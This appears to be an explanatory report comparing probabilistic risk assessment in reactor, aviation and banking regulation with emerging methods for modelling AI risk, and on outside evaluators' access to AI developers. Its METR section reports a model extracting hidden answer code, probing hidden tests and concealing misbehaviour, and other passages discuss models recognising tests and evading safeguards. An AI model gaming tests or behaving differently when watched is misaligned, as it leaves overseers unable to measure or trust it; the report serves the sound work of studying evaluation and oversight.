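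The private regulators proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would also sell their services to the firms they oversee. Government would license them and audit them against outcomes it set, which is much stronger supervision than the rating agencies had before the crisis. But the rating agencies' results looked good for years because house prices were rising. After the crisis, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, although issuers still pay for most ratings.

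### Criticism of reactor owners' calculations

In 1988, the NRC asked American reactor owners to search for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents. All of them chose to do this with a PRA. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter reactor safety, argued in *Failing the Grade* (2000) that the NRC was using the results without having set minimum standards for the calculations. Owners did not even define core damage the same way.

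Lochbaum compared plants with nearly identical designs. At Callaway in Missouri, the most likely cause of core damage was a flood in one room of electrical equipment. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, built from the same drawings, the owner had calculated that a flood in the corresponding room was ten times less likely to damage the core. The estimates for a small pipe break differed by a factor of 20. Some of his other comparisons are weaker. The estimates for the two reactors at Indian Point in New York differed by only 27%, which is small for two PRAs that used different methods.

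Lochbaum's most troubling case was Watts Bar in Tennessee. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), first calculated a core damage frequency of 1 in 3,030 per year, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. This was about nine times the figure for Sequoyah, an older TVA plant of similar design. A second calculation lowered the Watts Bar figure to 1 in 12,500, or 8 × 10⁻⁵, just below the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴. Lochbaum accused TVA of adjusting the numbers until they met the goal, but he did not show which inputs had changed or that the changes were wrong.

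The owner may have innocently replaced poor estimates with better ones, since analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions and then study the ones that dominate the result. But owners have a strong reason to look for excessive pessimism when their result is too high, and little reason to look for excessive optimism when it is already low. Even if every correction is sound, they will tend to make more corrections that lower the estimated risk than corrections that raise it.

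Lochbaum also checked one reactor owner's calculation against NRC records. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that stops the nuclear reaction by injecting a liquid. The owner had calculated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. If that rate applied to all 35 American reactors of this type, routine tests across the fleet should reveal one failure every 40 to 119 years. In a brief search of the records, Lochbaum found three plants that had reported a disabled system between December 1996 and August 1998. One belonged to the owner that made the calculation. At another, the system had not worked for at least 13 years. Three reports are a small sample, and the systems at different plants may not be equally reliable, but the figure of 1 in 16,666 was almost certainly too low for the fleet.

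The regulator's own studies could contain convenient assumptions too. In an NRC-commissioned study of the used-fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, analysts assumed that workers would start restoring cooling when the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. Two engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments to measure the water temperature. According to Lochbaum, the NRC kept the assumption, which made an accident look at least ten times less likely. The 737 MAX analysts had also assumed that people would respond promptly to a problem they might not notice.

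Much of the criticism about standards is now out of date. The industry's PRA standard dates from 2002, and the NRC began endorsing it in 2004. Peer reviews and the NRC's SPAR models now provide further checks. These changes make it harder for two owners to get very different results from the same design without explaining why. They do less to address design errors, which the risk assessments left out, as an NRC official admitted in 1999.

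### Which checks worked?

Backtesting worked best for detecting underreporting, but it needed many outcomes. Banks have 250 trading days a year, while a regulator of rare catastrophes may have no accidents to count. The regulator can still backtest parts of a model. Lochbaum could question a backup system's reliability without a core damage accident, and the FAA could have tested how quickly ordinary airline pilots responded to a false sensor reading.

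Regulators can also give several firms the same case and compare their answers, as Plosser and Santos did with shared loans. This shows which firms are more optimistic than others, even if nothing has failed. But the cases must be alike, and a new aircraft system or reactor design may have no equivalent at another firm.

A regulator can limit what a firm gains from its own estimate without having outcome data from that firm. The capital floor and aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures both do this. But the aviation rule applied only to failures that Boeing itself had rated as catastrophic, so it did not stop Boeing from relying on one sensor. Such limits are much weaker if the assessed party decides when they apply.

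Concealment is a different problem, because a regulator cannot correct a number using evidence it has never seen. The FAA would have needed to see the simulator result and each change to MCAS, and to have enough engineers to understand them. Neither required an accident to happen first, but there is less evidence of how well such access works. Researchers could use later defaults to show that banks had underreported risk, but a regulator of rare catastrophes might receive every document it asked for and still not learn for decades whether the estimates were honest.

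## Can the risks of advanced AI be modelled in this way?

Researchers have started to estimate the harm from advanced AI much as reactor analysts estimate core damage, by splitting an accident or attack into steps and giving each step a probability. These estimates can show which steps matter most and where experts disagree. They cannot yet show that an AI system meets a numerical limit on harm, and the most detailed ones come with advice against using the exact figures for decisions.

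AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. They test what a system can do, often with a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), and commit to certain safeguards if the system passes a given level. But the harm also depends on who uses the system, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Two systems with the same score can therefore pose very different risks, and a company that adds a safeguard cannot tell from the score how much risk it has removed.

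### Risk bands instead of point estimates

The closest adaptation of PRA is in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Assessors start from the features of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it can affect. They ask how each feature could lead to harm, either because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. For example, a system's knowledge of chemistry might help a poisoner, and gaps in that knowledge might lead it to tell a nurse the wrong dose. The assessors trace each pathway forwards from the system to the harm, and backwards from the harm to the features that would make it possible.

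They then place the pathway in one band for likelihood and another for severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. One formula for the likelihood multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because AI has no long record of failures from which to calculate exact probabilities. Suppose an assessor can say only that each of the three probabilities lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The product could then be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A regulator could use an estimate this coarse to tell a serious risk from a negligible one, but not to decide whether a system is just above or just below a limit.

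### Nine models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to get actual numbers. Its method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the field.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of completing each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful one.
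3. Estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, mainly from past attacks.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by repeated random sampling, as reactor analysts do, to get a range for the yearly damage.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine types of attack. It sorted attackers by operational capacity (OC), using a five-level scale from the research institute RAND.

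| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing and selling access to companies |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a bank's website; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4: a leading hacking organisation on an ordinary operation | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
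| OC5: a top-priority operation by a leading state | Espionage |

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For attacks on small firms, the researchers estimated that, without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds if the group completes every step, such as getting in, moving between computers and encrypting the files. The researchers gave the movement step a probability of 65% and the encryption step 80%, and the product for all steps was 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The yearly damage is therefore:

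10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

They used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts read descriptions of tasks from one of the benchmarks, at five levels of difficulty. For each level, they estimated how likely a group was to complete a step if its AI system could solve that task and all easier ones, but nothing harder.

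The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates, discussed their differences and then revised them. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Because of this workload, the human experts covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five different imaginary experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

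### How far apart were the estimates?

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario and got these ranges. "2025 AI" means a system that matches the best benchmark results as of October 2025, and "stronger AI" means one that can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, 2025 AI | 4 | 12 | 58 |
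| Attempts per group per year, 2025 AI | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds, 2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Yearly damage, 2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Yearly damage, stronger AI | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For 2025 AI, the top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator set a limit of $1 billion a year, the most likely damage would be a tenth of the limit, but the chance of exceeding it would be more than 5%.

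The most likely damage with 2025 AI is not comparable to the $102 million without AI, although the two figures are almost identical. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the figure with AI is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Multiplying the most likely values for the nine uncertain steps with 2025 AI gives a success probability of about 11%, nearly seven times the 1.6% in the table. The researchers measured the effect of AI by comparing the averages of the two distributions.

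By that measure, 2025 AI increased the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical with AI than without it, which lowers the average even if the attack is unchanged. At least part of the apparent reduction is therefore probably an error of the method.

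Both human and simulated experts assessed the small-firm scenario, and comparing their estimates gives some idea of how much to trust the rest. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage were up to 70% lower. Combined, these differences meant the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, perhaps because all five were the same model in different roles, so the 200-fold range above may be too narrow.

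The human experts were not all careful either. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Some reported wide uncertainty when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others showed almost no such pattern.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch gross errors, but it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

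### When one capability decides every step

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can give the wrong answer for the same reason as multiplying the failure probabilities of two generators. Suppose an attack has four steps and the attacker completes each with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. If a single capability, such as an AI system's skill at writing code, determines whether the attacker completes all four steps or none, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3, which is about 37 times as high.

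The true probability usually lies between the two. Suppose a quarter of attackers have a strong AI system and complete each step with probability 0.9, while the rest complete each with probability 0.1. The average for each step is still 0.3. But the probability that a randomly chosen attacker completes all four steps is 0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴, or about 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from attackers with the strong system. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Four filters that each miss 30% of dangerous requests give little more protection than one if the same trick gets past all of them.

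Murray and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. They asked experts for the probability of each step given that the previous step had succeeded, which is the correct quantity to multiply when each step can happen only after the one before it. They also asked for separate estimates at each level of AI capability, so that a strong system raises the probability of several steps together. Both methods depend on experts keeping the conditions in mind. An expert who habitually gives the overall probability of a step, instead of its probability given earlier success, will make the attack look too unlikely.

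*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, says that most current models assume their quantities are independent. It says modellers can rarely justify this assumption, since AI systems good at creating malicious software are probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, because a model with 5 quantities has 10 pairs that might be linked and one with 10 has 45. Each link also needs an estimate, and a badly estimated link can add more uncertainty than it removes.

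### A network for deciding whether a threshold is crossed

A Bayesian network makes these connections explicit. It is a diagram in which each circle represents an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects another. A table for each fact gives its probability for every combination of the facts that affect it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide whether an AI-enabled threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Its case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages.

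Here is an example with invented numbers. A regulator wants to know whether an AI system will cause losses from phishing to double within a year, and will demand an audit if the probability exceeds 30%. The outcome depends on whether the system can write convincing personal messages and whether email companies introduce a better filter. The regulator starts by giving each a 50% probability.

| Can the system write convincing messages? | Is there a better filter? | Probability that losses double |
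|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
| No | Either | 5% |

The overall probability that losses double is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5%, or 22.5%, where 40% is the average of the first two rows. The system then passes a test that 90% of capable systems and 30% of other systems pass. This raises the probability that it is capable from 50% to 75%, and the probability that losses double to about 31%, so the regulator demands an audit. If email companies then introduce the filter, the probability that losses double falls to about 16%.

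The example shows why the approach appeals to regulators, who can enter new evidence, include defences as well as attacks, and see which assumption led to the decision. But the tables grow quickly, since a fact that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs 1,024 probabilities. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent attackers who respond to the filter and companies that respond to the attackers. And the regulator in the example still had to find a source for the 60%, 20% and 5%, because the network doesn't supply them.

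### How far does the comparison with reactors hold?

Reactor analysts can make a fairly good list of what might fail because a plant has a known set of pumps, valves and pipes, although TEPCO's assessment still left out the tsunami. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates. The list of possible misuses is also open-ended. The classifications SaferAI used allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, and it modelled nine. SaferAI also could not start from past data for attacks that do not yet happen, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, because the number of attackers without AI is zero.

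The workshop paper warns that many current methods may therefore give only lower bounds on the risk, which makes them useful for comparing safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe. If a regulator's limit is $1 billion of damage a year, a lower bound of $2 billion shows that the system exceeds it, but a lower bound of $200 million does not show that the system meets it, because the scenarios left out could add any amount.

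Even the lower bound may not hold, because the estimates for the included scenarios might be too high. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and they leave out any improvement in defences.

Data on the individual steps are much poorer too. Engineers have recorded thousands of generator starts, including the failures, but criminals do not publish their failed attacks and victims often hide successful ones. Even the average ransom is uncertain. One security company that Murray and colleagues consulted put it at about $0.55 million, and another at about $2.73 million. No data connect a benchmark score to success in a real attack, so the risk models rely on expert judgement for that step. Researchers can measure part of the connection by comparing novices who have an AI system with novices who don't, but they could not run such a trial with a state's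 best hackers attacking real targets.

A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so experience from its early years remains relevant. The best AI systems' score on Cybench, by contrast, rose from 12.5% in May 2024 to 55% in October 2025. SaferAI's method allows for such progress, because anyone can enter a new system's score to get a new estimate. But this works only until systems can solve every task, because a strong system and a much stronger one would then get the same score. Attackers' habits change as well. The criminal group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Participants in the workshop thought that modellers should update a risk model whenever important evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable system, and not only on fixed dates. But they doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

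The most important difference may be that AI risks can involve an adversary. An attacker looks for the weakest point in a defence, whereas the height of a flood does not depend on where the dike is lowest. Suppose an attacker has three ways into a network, with success probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%. An attacker who chose at random would succeed about 6% of the time, but one who knows the network will choose the third way and succeed 10% of the time. If the defender closes that way completely, the attacker will use the second, so the probability of success falls only to 5%.

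Reactor and aircraft regulators have mostly left deliberate attacks out of their calculations. The FAA excludes sabotage from its rule on failure probabilities, and the NRC left it out of the 1986 safety goals because the agency had no basis for measuring the risk. By contrast, every scenario in the cyber models is a deliberate attack. An AI system could also become an adversary if it found ways around its safeguards or behaved differently when it detected a test.

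Finally, nobody can backtest a model of an AI catastrophe that has never happened. The workshop paper proposes partial checks, in which analysts vary an input to see whether the result changes, or test one part of the model with a controlled experiment. A model whose result stays stable under the first check can still be wrong.

Predictions about cyber crime are easier to check than those about most AI risks, because losses occur every year. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise appears, its makers have to explain why. SaferAI made a rough check of this sort on its estimates of damage without AI. The ten ransomware groups in its model would collect about $20 million in ransoms, which scales up to about $600 million for all such criminals if they earn similar amounts. One firm estimated actual ransoms in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms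 make up only a fifth of the modelled damage, and the check does not test the effect of AI. That effect will become harder to isolate as AI use spreads, because there will be fewer attackers who don't use it to serve as a comparison.

### Estimating rare behaviour from limited tests

Unlike reactor engineers, AI developers can copy a system and test it millions of times at little cost. By the 3/T rule, 3 million tests without a dangerous answer show with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is no higher than about one in a million. But at that rate, a system that received a billion requests a day would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low to observe directly.

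One way to estimate a very small probability with fewer tests is importance sampling, in which testers concentrate on inputs that are more likely to cause a failure and then adjust the result for how rare those inputs are in normal use. Suppose a system gives dangerous answers only to one type of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of all requests, and does so 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, so random testing would need about 10 million requests to find one failure on average. A tester who sent 10,000 requests of that type would see about 100 failures and could calculate the overall rate from them. But the tester has to know which type of request causes the failures and how common it is.

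Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare output by extrapolating from a system's internal scores. A language model gives each possible next word a score and tends to choose the highest, so testers can measure how close a forbidden word came to being chosen, even if it never was. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on small models, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than random testing.

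In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely a system was to respond in a particular harmful way to each request in a test. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, which let them extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in the test to larger numbers of requests. For example, the highest might be 10⁻¹² among 100 requests and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. If the exponent halves again with the next hundredfold increase, the highest among a million will be about 10⁻³. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

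All these methods assume that the test requests resemble those in real use. This assumption fails if an attacker searches for a phrase that defeats the safeguards, or if the system detects that it is being tested. Even a perfect estimate would give only the probability of a dangerous answer. A risk model would also need an estimate of how often a dangerous answer leads to harm.

### Proving a bound instead of estimating one

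*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing much of this estimation with mathematical proof. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system will satisfy the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated bound, provided the world model is right.

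Proofs are attractive to a regulator because they are usually much easier to check than to find. A regulator could check a proof without trusting the company that supplied it or understanding how the AI system works inside. A proof can also cover every input the world model allows, including ones an attacker would choose, so it isn't limited to typical requests.

But the bound applies only to the world model. As with the calculations that Ord and colleagues examined, even a small chance that the model is seriously wrong can matter far more than the proven figure. Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact, because it can include many possibilities and assume the worst among them, so that the bound holds if any one of them is right. This is plausible for an AI system that controls a machine with well-understood physics. It is much less plausible for a system that talks to millions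 of people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of what people will do with its answers, or a precise definition of all the harm that could result.

Regulators might therefore combine firm guarantees with probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends guarantees against events that society would never accept, and probabilities for the rest. Aviation already combines its probability ceilings with a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, which the FAA can enforce by inspecting a design. No one has yet shown how to provide an equivalent guarantee for an AI system that people use for thousands of purposes.

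### Should the limits be numbers?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues for numerical limits on risk. For instance, an AI system might not be allowed to raise the probability of a cyber attack costing a given amount by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper argues that such a limit is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm people want to avoid. It also lets a government treat different dangers consistently. A company that promises to act on "significant" assistance to criminals has also made a judgement about acceptable risk, but outsiders can't see what it is.

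The main objection is false precision. Some participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that the available data could support detailed models, and feared that the results would look more accurate than they were. They had good reason, since replacing human experts with simulated ones in the cyber estimates could change the predicted increase in damage by more than a factor of ten. A company could probably defend assumptions that put its estimated risk above or below almost any limit.

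Modellers reply that they publish ranges, and that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. They also argue that two models can give different estimates of the total damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Similarly, the teams that studied the ammonia plant ranked the accidents much more consistently than they estimated their frequencies. These are good reasons to build the models and use them to set priorities, but they do not justify approving a system because its estimated risk is below a limit.

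Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. In the ransomware example, suppose society would accept another $100 million of damage a year. With everything else unchanged, the probability of a successful attack could rise from 6.4% to just under 13%. Experts would then judge which benchmark task indicates that an AI system could cause that rise, and the company would have to add safeguards before releasing a system that could solve it. The NRC's safety goals relate to its ordinary rules in a similar way.

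Governments have so far put numbers on the severity of AI risks but not on their probability. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53 concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

The European Union asks for more analysis but also sets no limit. Companies can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to model how their most advanced systems could cause large-scale harm. The Code names four types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must build scenarios, use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", and estimate both the probability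 and the severity of the harm. But the Code does not define the state of the art, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus about what it is. The Code also accepts estimates in words, so a company can comply by calling a risk "moderate" without giving a probability.

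## Who would supply the numbers for an AI risk model?

AI developers would supply most of the numbers. To estimate the harm from an AI system, a regulator needs to know what the system can do, how often its safeguards fail and what people use it for. The regulator can learn little of this without the developer's help. Outside researchers have gained much more access since 2025, but usually by invitation and on terms they negotiated with the company they were checking.

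### The inputs and who holds them

| Input | Who holds it now | Can an outsider reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test results | Developers, and outside testers for some systems | Often, if the system is public and so is the test |
| Safeguard failure rates | Developers, and testers who attack public systems | Partly: an outsider can count successful attacks, but not how many the company's internal monitors catch |
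| Logs of use and misuse | Developers and companies that host their systems | No |
| Incident records | Developers, victims and public databases | Only for incidents that somebody outside noticed |
| Security against theft of the system | Developers | No, unless the developer allows a test |
| Estimates of how capability becomes harm | Experts and whoever commissions them | Yes, but another panel may give very different numbers |

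In SaferAI's ransomware model, doubling the number of attempted attacks doubles the damage, just as doubling their success rate does. A developer's logs would be the most direct evidence of how many attackers use its system. Jackson and colleagues list these logs among the sources that could show when a risk model's assumptions are out of date. But logs contain customers' private data, and nobody has complete logs for a system that people can download and run themselves.

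Public incident records are a poor substitute. According to Jackson and colleagues, they often show that an attack happened but not which AI tools the attackers used. Databases of software flaws usually omit AI's role in finding or exploiting a flaw, even when other sources have confirmed it.

An outsider can commission expert estimates without the developer's permission. But experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or real incidents to start from, so even an independent panel may depend on developers for evidence.

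### How a scoring rule changed one result

A test can have several defensible results even when an outsider runs it. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the tasks to AI systems. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. METR (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also used code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

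| How METR counted cheating | Task length completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a system's measured success rate. Suppose a system tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester discards those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. The rate exceeds 50% only under the last rule.

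METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. A regulator could choose one rule for scoring cheating in advance to make results easier to compare, but the best rule depends on the purpose. An honest solution matters to someone who wants working software but not to a criminal breaking into a company, and finding a hidden answer may take some of the same skills as finding a way into a network. For a model of cyber attacks, METR's standard rule could therefore make the system look less dangerous than it is. The regulator would also have to standardize the instructions given to the system, because METR believes their wording can affect how often a system cheats.

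METR's own measurement was too uncertain to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of other leading systems. METR still concluded that it was not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

Estimates of a model's abilities can be very uncertain even when nobody disputes whether it cheated. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours half the time, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks that could show its upper limit. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In November 2026, METR researchers again reported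 that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Do tests show how a system behaves in use?

Some AI systems can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several systems 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example of each, the best system would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This does not show that a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment but did not publish how often this happened.

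If a system does behave better when it recognises a test, running more tests will not remove the error. Suppose it gave no dangerous answers in 3 million tests, but recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well in those because it did. Only the other 300,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about one in 100,000 rather than one in a million. A tester needs to know the 90% figure to make this correction, but a system may recognise a test without writing that down.

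A falling rate of bad behaviour is therefore ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

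Test conditions can also differ from those in ordinary use. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cyber evaluations are deliberately run with lowered safeguards to measure an AI model's underlying capability. A risk model that uses such a result must also include the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards in the public version. Otherwise it will overstate the risk from ordinary access, though it will understate the risk if the developer's estimate of that probability is too low.

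Tests may also overstate how useful a system is in real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and normal jobs. All of METR's tasks can be scored automatically, none requires coordination with other AI agents, and few involve heavy penalties for mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply. His comparison uses real work, but it depends on the data those companies chose to publish, and he notes that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality.

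The choice of data also affected an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times the earlier rate, and that METR got 1.9 after including models Anthropic had not released. In informal polls and interviews, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A regulator that had only the polls would have started from a very different number.

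### What can outsiders check?

Before a release, outside testers often work through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. METR (2026) had this access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. It was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, but its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR said the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

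Secure hardware can protect both sides' secrets during a test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) went into a protected computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions to look for content harmful in that country. Developers cannot train a system on questions they have never seen, but the system might still recognise that it is being tested. The method also gives outsiders no information about past incidents or misuse.

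Another approach is to review the developer's own argument that its system is safe. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and interviews with staff. For a review of a February 2026 report, METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the report is "significantly redacted".

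METR's most detailed review lasted from August to October 2026, and Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that the company had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's best guess for October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but it said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that includes the threshold of 2.

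Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

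### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

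Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

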